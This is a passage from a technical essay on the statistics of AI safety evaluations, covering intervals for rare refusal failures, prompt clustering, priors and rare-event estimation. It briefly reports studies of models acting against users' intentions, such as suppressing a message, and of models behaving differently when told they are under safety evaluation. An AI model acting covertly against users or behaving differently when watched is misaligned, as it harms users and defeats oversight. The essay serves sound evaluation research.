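Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, used the HiBayES software to study when language models act against their users' intentions, for example by suppressing a message. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. Many combinations of model and workplace showed no such behaviour. OpenAI's o3, for instance, showed none in seven of the 11 workplaces, including one with 2,201 samples. Maximum likelihood would have put the intercepts for these combinations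 at minus infinity, but the Bayesian model kept them finite.

Finite estimates can still be uninformative. For one of their main questions, Järviniemi and colleagues left six of the 23 models out of the plot because the results "largely reflect merely our choice of priors". In some fits, the four chains did not all converge, and the researchers discarded the chains with a lower log-likelihood than the best one. If the discarded chains had sampled a real but smaller part of the posterior, the resulting interval would be too narrow.

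In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when told that a request is part of a safety evaluation. They fitted a random intercept for each test item. The pilot collected 840 responses per model from only 20 items, using two wordings, three framings and seven samples of each combination. In one model, a single item accounted for 29 of the 48 harmful responses.

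Burnat and Davidson illustrate the danger of treating runs as independent with a check on the seven items whose two wordings matched most closely. Counting 98 matched sets of responses as independent, they got a p-value of 0.001 for the effect of evaluation framing on refusals. A test on all 20 items, using one value per item, gave 0.007. The seven items thus seemed to give stronger evidence than the full set, partly because the effect was larger in them, but Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that the test on the seven items overstates the evidence.

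The Bayesian model gave a narrower interval than clustered standard errors did. Its estimate of how much later training changed the effect of evaluation framing on harmful compliance was −1.15 in log-odds (−1.80 to −0.51). The estimate with clustered standard errors was −0.99 (about −1.85 to −0.13), and a cluster bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.18. Burnat and Davidson attribute the narrower interval partly to the model's stronger assumptions and partly to their use of a fast approximation instead of Monte Carlo sampling. The approximation understates the tails of the posterior in small samples.

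Another likely reason is that the model has a random intercept for each item but no random effect of framing. It lets items differ in how often they produce harm but not in how they respond to the framing, and a hierarchical model corrects only for the dependence it includes.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also fits its logistic model with variational Bayes, a fast approximation. It does integrate over the random effects on the probability scale, so its reported rates are averages rather than rates for a typical case.

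### Priors on the rate

The prior hardly matters with thousands of failures, but with six it can move both limits of the interval. Even a prior that looks neutral may favor some rates over others. A uniform prior is flat on the probability scale but not on the log-odds scale. The ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 9% to 50% are about equally wide in log-odds, yet the uniform prior gives the first a probability of 0.9% and the second 41%. A prior that is flat on the log-odds scale instead puts unlimited weight near 0% and 100%, and it doesn't yield a proper posterior when there are no failures.

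The next table compares four priors that evaluators have used. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) used Beta(0.5, 0.5) for each of 100 harmful prompts because the researchers expected refusal probabilities to be very high or very low. The two normal priors are on the log-odds scale.

| Prior | Source | Probability that the rate is below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
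| Beta(1, 1), uniform | Bowyer and colleagues | 1% | 0.1% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* | 6% | 2% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Luettgau and colleagues | 0.0002% | practically 0% |
| Normal, mean −3, standard deviation 3 | Järviniemi and colleagues | 30% | 10% |

The prior in the third row comes from capability examples, where success rates near 50% are common. Using it for a safety suite would mean strongly assuming that the model fails often. Järviniemi and colleagues call the prior in the last row uninformative, and it is much more sensible for rare behaviour.

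### Priors on the spread

The prior on the spread determines how strongly failures in one scenario count as evidence about the others. Some of the HiBayES examples use a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which puts 95% probability on spreads below 0.2 in log-odds. Real spreads can be much larger. Weidener and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.64 between prompts in their main benchmark. The fitted value for the constructed suite was 3.7. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, used a half-t prior with three degrees of freedom and scale 2.5, which gives a 24% chance of a spread above 3.7.

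If we apply the half-normal prior with scale 0.1 to the constructed suite, the posterior for the spread is almost the same as the prior, with a scale of about 0.11. Five failures in one scenario are strong evidence of clustering, but not strong enough to outweigh a prior that nearly rules it out. As a result, the model treats the 200 results as nearly independent, even though it is hierarchical.

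A prior can also supply information that the suite lacks. The earlier suite that happened to miss its weak scenarios had one failure in 200 prompts and a true average rate of 3.5%. The adjusted Wilson interval had an upper limit of 2.9%, below the true rate. The beta-binomial model's interval, about 0.4% to 13%, contains the true rate, but only because the prior favours strong clustering. If the scenarios were all alike, that upper limit would be unnecessarily high, at more than four times the 2.8% of a Clopper-Pearson interval.

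### Reporting sensitivity

Because of this dependence, a single credible interval is not enough when failures are few. The analyst should repeat the analysis with several defensible priors on the rate and on the spread. For the constructed suite:

| Prior on the rate | Prior on the spread | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | d ~ Gamma(1, 1) | 1.0% to 15.5% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | d ~ Gamma(1, 1) | 0.7% to 13% |
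| Uniform | ICC uniform from 0 to 1 | 1.0% to 15.5% |
| Uniform | ICC fixed at 0.1 | 0.5% to 6% |
| Normal(0, 1) on log-odds | Half-normal, scale 0.1, on log-odds | 2.4% to 8% |

The first three rows agree fairly well. Only the last two rows support a claim that the failure rate is below 10%, and their priors rule out strong clustering. A developer making that claim would again need outside evidence that clustering is weak.

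Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, in which the analyst simulates data from the priors alone and judges whether the results look plausible. This check would reveal the problem with the priors in the last row, because fewer than one in 1,000 suites simulated from them would have as few as six failures in 200.

### Coverage at a single rate

Frequentists object that a 95% credible interval doesn't guarantee 95% coverage at any particular true rate. The 95% is an average over the prior, so good coverage at common rates can hide poor coverage at rare ones. With 200 independent results and a uniform prior, coverage averaged over all rates is exactly 95%, but it is 92% at a true failure rate of 0.5% and zero at 0.01%. Even with no observed failures, the interval starts at 0.013%, so it always excludes a true rate of 0.01%. A one-sided interval that starts at zero would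 avoid this particular problem. Good coverage at a failure rate of 40% doesn't help a developer whose models all have very low failure rates.

Bayesians reply that testers want to know which rates are plausible given the one data set they have, whereas coverage describes how intervals would perform over imaginary repetitions. Luettgau and colleagues argue that others can criticise the priors because analysts have to state them, and that treating all performance levels as equally likely is often unreasonable. Bowyer and colleagues prefer broad uniform priors, so that the results and not the analyst's expectations determine the error bars. Luettgau and colleagues' position is stronger for failure rates near zero, because using a uniform prior means expecting failures to be common.

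The other methods for clustered data don't offer the guarantee either, except for test inversion that allows every possible spread, which offers it only if the model has the right form. Test inversion gives an upper limit of about 17% for the constructed suite, not far above the 15.5% from the beta-binomial model with its original priors.

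## What can be claimed when no failure was observed

For the constructed suite, with six failures in 200 results, the adjusted Wilson interval, the mixed-effects model and the beta-binomial model gave similar upper limits, between 13% and 16%. If there had been no failures, the limits would no longer be similar, because all three methods use the way failures bunch together to estimate how strongly results cluster.

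### Where each method stalls

When every result is a pass, the effective sample size method fails at its first step because both variances in the ICC are zero. The estimated ICC is then 0/0, and the design effect is undefined. An analyst who uses a design effect of 1 anyway is assuming independence without evidence.

When no failures are observed, the mixed-effects logistic model fits the data equally well whether scenarios are identical or very different, because for every value of the spread σ, the probability of a clean suite approaches 1 as the intercept falls toward minus infinity. The likelihood interval that worked for six failures also becomes too short. In RefusalBench's positive control, seven models each refused all 75 harmful requests, which were repeated runs of 15 prompts. For each model, the interval would include average failure rates up to 12%, even allowing any spread between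 prompts. But if all runs of a prompt agree, a model with a true failure rate of 13% would still refuse all 15 prompts 12% of the time, and the interval would miss the true rate each time.

The ordinary bootstrap intervals, as before, run from 0% to 0%.

The Bayesian model gives a usable interval, but the prior largely determines its width. For the positive control, with prompts as clusters, Bowyer and colleagues' beta-binomial model gives an upper limit of about 14.5%. The median ICC rises from 0.59 under the prior to about 0.69 under the posterior, even though no failures were observed, because a result with no failures is more likely when failures cluster. Fixing the ICC at 0 would lower the upper limit to 4.7%, and fixing it at 1 would raise it to 20.6%.

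An analyst with no failures therefore has to assume a value for the ICC, or use a limit that holds for every value.

### The positive control recalculated

If m independent units all pass, the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the failure rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/m). The limit therefore depends on what counts as a unit. Weidener and colleagues built 15 prompts from eight templates and ran each prompt five times, so the natural choices of unit are the run (m = 75), the prompt (m = 15) and the template (m = 8).

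| Assumption | Independent units | Upper limit for the failure rate | Lowest compatible refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs are independent | 75 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Runs of a prompt always agree | 15 | 21.8% | 78.2% |
| Prompts of a template always agree | 8 | 36.9% | 63.1% |

All three rows describe the same 75 refusals under different assumptions about correlation. The limits apply to the failure rate over prompts or templates like those tested. The data contain no evidence that any of the seven models complies with a third of such requests.

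If the prompts are independent, the true limit must lie between the first two rows. Suppose each prompt has its own failure probability p, and the average over prompts is θ. The chance that a random prompt passes five times is the average of (1 − p)⁵. Because (1 − p)⁵ is convex, this average ranges from (1 − θ)⁵, when all prompts have the same failure probability, to 1 − θ, when every prompt either always fails or never fails. So the 21.8% limit is valid for any ICC and any distribution of failure probabilities. If only the templates are independent, the safe limit is 36.9% by the same argument.

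The other models' results suggest that assuming full agreement between runs is too pessimistic. If all five runs of a prompt always agreed, every model's number of refusals would be a multiple of five. Of the 12 models that complied at least once, only GLM-5, with 55 refusals, has such a count. The other 11 must each have refused at least one prompt on some runs but not on others. This is only indirect evidence about the seven models with perfect scores, since their refusals may have a different cause, such as a content filter.

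### Partial agreement between runs

For an ICC between 0 and 1, the beta-binomial model gives the probability of no failures directly. With an ICC of 0.5, the probability that one prompt passes five times is

P(no failure in five runs) = (1 − θ)(1 − θ/2)(1 − θ/3)(1 − θ/4)(1 − θ/5)

Each factor is the chance that the next run passes if all earlier runs of that prompt have passed. The chance of failure falls from θ on the first run to θ/2 on the second and θ/5 on the fifth, because each pass makes it more likely that the model handles that prompt safely. Raising the product to the 15th power gives the probability that all 15 prompts pass. Setting that probability equal to 0.025 and solving for θ gives an upper limit of 10.4%.

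The design-effect shortcut gives a higher limit. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the effective sample size is 25 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/25), or 13.7%.

The two limits differ because the shortcut matches the variance of the number of failures, whereas the upper limit depends on the probability of no failures. When θ is small, the model's probability that a prompt fails in exactly y of its five runs is about θ/y, for y of at least 1. Prompts that fail at least once then fail 2.2 times on average. The variance gives more weight to prompts with more failures, and the average with that weighting is 3, which is the design effect. To find the probability of no failures, the analyst should divide the 75 runs by 2.2 rather than 3, which leaves about 34 equivalent independent runs instead of 25.

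Even a correct ICC doesn't determine the upper limit. Suppose the runs of half the prompts always agree, and the runs of the other prompts fail independently at the average rate. The ICC is still 0.5, but the limit is 8.3%. If most prompts never fail and the rest fail slightly more than half the time, the same ICC gives a limit of 12.5%. Observing no failures gives no reason to prefer one of these patterns over another.

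The ICC within prompts affects whether these models can be said to meet Weidener and colleagues' benchmark of refusing at least 95% of such requests. In the beta-binomial model, the two-sided upper limit for the failure rate exceeds 5% once the ICC is above about 0.02, but a one-sided 95% bound stays below 5% up to an ICC of about 0.14.

Weidener and colleagues report an ICC of about 0.022 for prompts in their main benchmark, which would give a two-sided limit of 5.0%. That limit is probably too low, because the ICC seems to come from responses pooled over all 19 models, whose overall refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95%. When models differ that much, prompts can account for only a small share of the variance. Five runs of one prompt on one model may agree much more closely than an ICC of 0.022 implies.

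### How many scenarios a claim needs

The same calculation gives the suite size needed for a given bound. If results within a scenario always agree, only the number of scenarios matters, not the number of runs. Bounding the population failure rate below 1% then takes about 300 scenarios without a failure by the rule of three (299 exactly), or 368 with the two-sided limit.

Weaker correlation between prompts in the same scenario reduces the number of scenarios needed. The next table gives this number for a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, using the beta-binomial model and assuming that no prompt fails.

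| ICC within scenarios | 10 prompts per scenario | 100 prompts per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 103 | 58 |
| 1 | 299 | 299 |

At an ICC of 0.5, increasing the prompts per scenario from 10 to 100 cuts the number of scenarios needed from 103 to 58 but raises the number of responses from 1,030 to 5,800. All of these figures assume that the scenarios are independent, and 299 variations on a few templates would not be.

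These are minimum sizes, and a model that meets the target may still fail the test. If results within a scenario always agree, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 299 scenarios without a failure. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A developer who expects a rate only slightly below 1% needs a larger suite and a plan that tolerates a few failures.

Many existing suites are far smaller. In Xu and colleagues' housing-scam test, one model raised no false alarms in 60 legitimate conversations, which were grouped into 20 scenario families. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 6.0% if the conversations are independent, and 16.8% if only the families are independent.

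### Whether a prompt can ever fail

Testers may also want to know what share of prompts could produce a failure if run enough times. A finite number of runs can give a useful lower bound on this share, but not a useful upper bound. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, shows this for the share of mathematics problems that a model can ever solve, and the same argument applies to failures.

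A single failure proves that a prompt's failure probability is above zero, but a run of passes can't distinguish zero from one in a billion. The share of prompts with a nonzero failure probability is therefore at least the share that failed at least once, and it could be as high as 100%.

In Ye's example, a model solved 89.1% of 1,060 problems at least once in 128 runs each, and the interval for the share it can ever solve is 89.1% to 100%. When no failures are observed in a suite, the corresponding interval for the share of prompts that can ever fail is 0% to 100%.

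More runs of each prompt raise the lower end. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the queries when it always chose the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them when 10,000 responses were sampled per query. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

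Any model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some positive probability, so in principle 100% of prompts can fail. It is more useful to ask how many prompts fail at or above a stated rate, because finite data can put an upper bound on that number. None of the 15 positive-control prompts failed in five independent runs each. A prompt that fails at least half the time would pass all five runs with a probability of at most 1/32, or 3.1%, so the result rules out, at the one-sided 95% level, that any of the 15 fails that often. It doesn't rule out that up to five of them fail 10% of the time, since five such prompts would all pass every run with a probability of 7%. All 15 could easily have a failure rate of 1%.

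*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, running each prompt three times at first and then up to 100 times. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the longer test. This is expected, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of passing three runs but only a 37% chance of passing 100.

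Broadwater also argues that short tests understate the overall risk. Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 in the short test, which ran each prompt three times, but failed 19.5% of the time in the long test, which ran each prompt 100 times. The extra runs alone can't explain this gap, because they don't change the expected average failure rate. The long test's results would score about 0.88 under the study's scoring rule, so something else, perhaps the grading, probably differed between the tests.

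The design of Broadwater's study supports claims about how often particular prompts fail under particular settings, but not about risk categories with only five prompts each. Broadwater describes the results as specific to the conditions tested. Broadwater also treats independence between runs as an approximation and warns that error bars based on it may be too narrow.

### Bounds for a single prompt

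For one fixed prompt, clustering between prompts does not matter, and the binomial formulas apply if the runs are independent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful response to such a prompt.

They add a search that can give a lower limit above zero even when ordinary sampling finds nothing. The possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the model assigns a probability to every branch. The search works as follows:

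1. Start from the empty response and extend the most promising partial response by its likeliest next tokens.
2. Rank partial responses by their probability and by how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful text.
3. When a partial response is already harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.
4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

The total cannot exceed the true probability, because the search adds the exact probability of each harmful response it finds and counts none twice. The bound remains valid if the ranking is poor, though it becomes less useful. The guarantee depends on the grader, which in several experiments was a list of three forbidden terms.

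In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for bomb-making ingredients. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful response, which gave a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0% to 5.2% for the probability of one. With the same budget, the search gave a proven lower limit of 0.0000425%. The upper limit from sampling is more than 100,000 times this lower limit, so the true rate remains almost unknown.

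A lower bound on the failure rate can only show that a model is not perfectly safe, although Nazeri and colleagues describe their framework as a way to certify safety. A safety claim needs an upper bound, and their only upper bound comes from ordinary sampling. For Phi-4, it was 26.4% in most settings, which corresponds to 12 responses with no failures. The results also cover only the prompts tested, and they leave the extension to distributions of prompts to future work.

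### Estimating very rare harmful outputs

Ordinary sampling needs rapidly more runs as failures become rarer. It takes about 300,000 runs without a failure to bound one prompt's failure probability below one in 100,000, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, put the number needed to estimate such a probability reliably at around a million. Several new methods need fewer runs because they produce failures deliberately and then correct the estimate for how they produced them.

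Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, called the proposal, which gives harmful responses more often. They then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x | original) / P(x | proposal)

The sum runs over k sampled responses, and h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the proposal produces a harmful response 1,000 times as often as the original model, each occurrence counts for 1/1,000 of a failure. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

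Importance sampling is unbiased, but a single estimate can be far too low. Suppose a model can fail in two equally likely ways and the proposal distribution makes only one of them common. Most estimates will then be about half the true probability, with misleadingly small error bars, because the other kind of failure never appears in the sample. When it does appear, which is rare, it has a very large weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) identify this under-coverage as a central difficulty in designing proposals in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

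Yang and colleagues also point out that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the failure to build its proposal distribution, and a model with no observed failures provides none. They instead train the proposal distribution on a signal that rises as a response gets closer to the failure, which requires no examples to start. They tested this on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, estimates from 128 samples on GPT-2 had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. This is impressive for such rare events, but a safety limit based on these estimates still has to allow for an error that large.

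Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of a separate proposal distribution. They generate many responses in parallel and pause at set points to group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They copy responses in sparsely filled groups and drop some in crowded ones, while keeping each group's total probability weight unchanged. Finally, they add up the weights of the harmful responses to estimate the probability of a harmful response. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, though a poor grouping makes it less precise.

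Any of these methods can still return exactly zero if it finds no failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study this problem for methods that search for rare inputs, which often return zero. Standard error measures based on logarithms or ratios become infinite at zero, so earlier work first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. This choice changed which method ranked best, and with a much heavier penalty on underestimates, a method that tends to overestimate could score better than a less biased one. Safety testers who want an upper limit usually have good reason to prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

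A precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful responses. For one query, they estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful response at five in a trillion, but at 0.15% for the worst rewrite. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimates were zero for the original query and 14% for its worst rewrite.

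They then used the estimates from 30% of the rewrites to accurately predict the worst failure probability among the other 70%. But they seem to have split the rewrites at random, in which case nearly every original query had rewrites in both groups. The test would then show that the method can predict failures on new wordings of familiar queries, which is easier than predicting them on new queries.

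A method can cover many prompts at once if the testers first define the distribution the prompts come from. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, define it by using a second language model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens. They then raise the severity threshold in steps. At each step, they keep the prompts with the most severe responses, generate similar prompts and estimate the chance of reaching the next threshold. They multiply these chances to estimate the probability of the most severe level. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the tested model's internals.

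This approach requires a severity score that varies among non-failing responses. Eshra and colleagues measured excessive length and repetition, which have natural scores, whereas a refusal test often records only a pass or a failure. Their estimates also changed substantially with the model that generated the prompts, so they present them as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

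## This benchmark or scenarios beyond it

In RefusalBench's positive control, 75 refusals in 75 runs gave an upper limit on the failure rate of 4.8% if all runs are independent, and 21.8% if runs of the same prompt always agree. Both limits can be correct because they can apply to different rates. The fixed-benchmark rate is the model's expected failure rate on exactly the prompts in the suite, while the population rate is its expected failure rate over the wider set of scenarios the suite is meant to represent.

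For these 15 prompts, the 4.8% limit holds however much the prompts differ. If prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of 75 refusals is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ)⁵. For a given average failure rate, this product is largest when every prompt has the same failure probability, which is the worst case and the one the binomial formula assumes. The data therefore support the claim that the seven models refuse these 15 prompts at least 95% of the time, provided that repeated runs of one prompt are independent. For other prompts of the same kind, the safe limit is at least 21.8%.

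### Two rates and two variances

Suppose a suite has m scenarios with one prompt each, and testers run each prompt n times. Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how much results vary between runs of the same prompt. Let V be the variance of the failure probabilities between scenarios. If testers repeated the evaluation on the same suite, only the runs would change. If they also drew new scenarios, the failure probabilities would change too:

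variance for the fixed-benchmark rate = W / (mn)

variance for the population rate = V / m + W / (mn)

V and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. The ICC between runs of one scenario is V/(V + W). More runs reduce the first variance toward zero, but the second never falls below V/m.

If ten of 20 prompts always fail and the other ten never do, every evaluation that runs each prompt five times gives exactly 50%. W is zero, so the estimate of the fixed-benchmark rate has no sampling error. But V is 0.25, and another draw of 20 scenarios could easily contain seven or 13 that always fail. The standard error for the population rate is √(0.25/20), or 11 percentage points, and a Wilson interval based on 20 independent scenarios runs from 30% to 70%. Pooling all 100 runs gives a Wilson interval of 40% to 60%, which is needlessly wide for the fixed-benchmark rate and too narrow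 for the population rate.

In practice, testers don't know that W is zero. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents with four runs per task, warns that zero or four failures in four runs do not show that an agent will always be safe or always fail on that task. With one run per prompt, the data contain no information about W. The six failures in the constructed suite could come from six prompts that always fail or from 200 prompts that each fail 3% of the time. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with one run per task, an interval that is valid for every possible set of tasks must sometimes stay wide even when each task always gives the same result.

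The ordinary binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval of 1.1% to 6.4% is valid, if conservative, for the model's failure rate on the suite's own 200 prompts. It assumes that all prompts share one failure probability, and Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that the number of failures has its heaviest tails in that case. The interval is too narrow for the failure rate on other scenarios, for which the adjusted Wilson interval was 0.6% to 13.2%.

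### Which rate to report

NIST calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and advises evaluators to say which one they are estimating. The choice can change a conclusion, because some pairs of models in NIST's analysis may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The most common error bar is the standard deviation of question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. NIST considers it valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

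The fixed-benchmark rate suits comparisons on a published suite because, as Ye explains, a repeat of such an evaluation would use the same problems, so the differences between problems aren't sampling noise. It also suits regression testing, in which a developer reruns a suite on each new version of a model to see whether anything has become worse. Suppose the old version always fails 10 of 20 prompts, and the new version always fails the same 10 and two more. The new version's failure rate on this suite is 10 percentage points higher, and the developer should look into those two prompts without waiting for a larger sample.

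That result provides little evidence about other scenarios. Only two of the 20 scenarios differ between the versions, and an exact test that treats scenarios as the independent units gives a p-value of 0.5. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of AI agents that repair rule violations in code, likewise points out that when only four cases differ, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.125, even if all four differ in the same direction.

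The fixed target also requires fewer assumptions. Testers produce the randomness themselves when they sample responses, so it doesn't matter where the prompts came from. An interval for the population rate needs an assumption that links the tested scenarios to the untested ones. *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) makes this point for statistics in general and adds that the two guarantees differ even when the two intervals have the same formula.

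A claim that a model is safe to use must be about the population rate, because users won't restrict themselves to the suite's prompts. A developer could train a model to refuse every prompt in a suite, which would bring the fixed-benchmark rate to zero but might leave the population rate unchanged. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts the fixed-benchmark rate as the target only where the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions or an attempt on a famous open problem. This restriction seems too strict for regression testing, where each new failure is a defect worth fixing, but it is right for headline safety rates.

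The choice matters less when testers compare two similar models on the same prompts. Miller recommends analysing the difference between the models' scores on each question, which cancels out any difficulty the models share. Wang measured the remaining noise for a very large number of model pairs and found that repeated runs usually contributed more of it than the choice of questions, so extra runs can make such comparisons much more precise. However, all of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and which source of noise is larger depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2.

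### How far the pooled interval misses

Ye observes that success probabilities on many benchmarks cluster near 0 and 1, which makes W small and the gap between the two targets large. Ye calculated how much the share of problems solved at least k times in 128 runs would vary, for a range of values of k. On a distribution fitted to Monkey Business, a data set of repeated model answers, the median variance ratio over k was 0.058 between fixed problems and newly drawn ones, so the standard error with fixed problems was about a quarter as large. For the average pass rate, the variance ratio at 128 runs would usually be even smaller. With an ICC of 0.74, for example, it would be about 0.003.

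Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for average pass rates in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, five times with each of two versions of the instructions, for 15,840 graded runs. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. The pooled Wilson interval, which treats all runs as independent, was typically 2.05 times too narrow for the pass rate on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the pass rate on the fixed 99.

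Both factors follow from the formulas above, using the median ICC of 0.744. For the population rate, the design effect with five runs is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4, so the interval should be twice as wide. For the fixed-benchmark rate, the pooled formula uses V + W instead of W alone, which overstates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.744), again about 4. The two factors match by coincidence. With 20 runs per problem, the pooled interval would be almost four times too narrow for new problems.

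In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled interval almost always contained the fixed-benchmark rate but contained the population rate only 60% to 72% of the time. The interval designed for the fixed benchmark contained the fixed-benchmark rate 91% to 95% of the time and the population rate only 12% to 48% of the time. Using the wrong interval is therefore a much more serious error when making claims about new problems than when reporting on a fixed set.

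A safety suite doesn't necessarily have such a large gap. Most of its failure probabilities are near 0, which doesn't by itself make V large compared with W. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, V is zero and the two variances are identical. The gap is wide when most failures come from a few prompts that fail nearly every time.

### What more runs buy

The table shows standard errors for an overall failure rate of 3% and an ICC of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, assuming that scenarios are independent. These figures are for planning, since an interval near 0% should use the methods in the earlier sections.

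| Scenarios × runs | Responses | Standard error, fixed-benchmark rate | Standard error, population rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 × 5 | 500 | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| 500 × 1 | 500 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 100 × 25 | 2,500 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| 500 × 5 | 2,500 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 2,500 × 1 | 2,500 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The precision of the fixed-benchmark rate depends only on the total number of responses. Running the same 100 scenarios 25 times each instead of five takes five times as many responses but barely improves the precision of the population rate.

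Repeated runs can reduce the population variance by a factor of at most 1 + W/V, which equals 1/ICC. Zhou and colleagues call this limit the variance ceiling. The median ceiling across their models was 1.34, so even unlimited runs would make the interval only 14% narrower for the median model and 23% narrower for the model that varied most between runs. Repetition can help more on other benchmarks. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, W is twice V and the ceiling is 3. Two runs per question then cut the variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half.

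If responses were the only cost, one run per scenario would always be best for the population rate. But new scenarios also cost money to write and check. Zhou and colleagues minimise the variance for a fixed budget, which gives

best number of runs = √( (W/V) × (cost of a scenario / cost of a run) )

On their benchmark, five runs per problem would be best if a new problem cost as much as about 73 to 88 generated answers. They recommend at least two or three runs in any case, because one run per problem can't separate W from V. They based this advice on models that passed 31% to 87% of the problems. A safety suite with six failures would need many more runs to estimate either W or V well.

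Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise between runs, even if it takes less computation. If a model's success probabilities on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each becomes 0 or 1 at temperature zero, because the model always chooses its most likely answer. W falls to zero, but V triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The test also measures the model at a different temperature from the one people use.

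Repeated runs still help find prompts that fail only sometimes. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, the first few runs exposed many of the failing combinations of scenario and attack.

### How much refusals vary between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) directly measures how much refusals vary from run to run. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model graded each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

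Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different grades across the 20 settings. At a single temperature, the share was lower, from 5% to 12% at temperature zero and from 13% to 24% at temperature one. Some variation remains at temperature zero because the computer can do the arithmetic in a different order from run to run.

Part of the instability comes from the grading. Counting partial compliance as full compliance lowered the average share of unstable prompts from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal lowered the share to 11.4%. On two of the models, the share fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the responses that two judge models graded alike. Instability also varied by subject. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests.

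Larsen argues that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This can happen for individual prompts but is much less likely for the average rate. A prompt's contribution to W is at most about 0.27 times its chance of giving both passes and failures in five runs. Even if 24% of the prompts give such mixed results, W is at most 0.064, and with 876 prompts run once each, the standard error for the fixed-benchmark rate is below 0.9 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 21% of the time, so its standard error for the population rate would be about 1.4 percentage points if the prompts were independent draws.

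*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) also found that changes in individual results mostly offset each other, although one summary measure still moved by up to 0.06. At temperature zero, between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed from run to run. Neither study establishes how much results vary for the largest current models.

### Scenarios that nobody sampled

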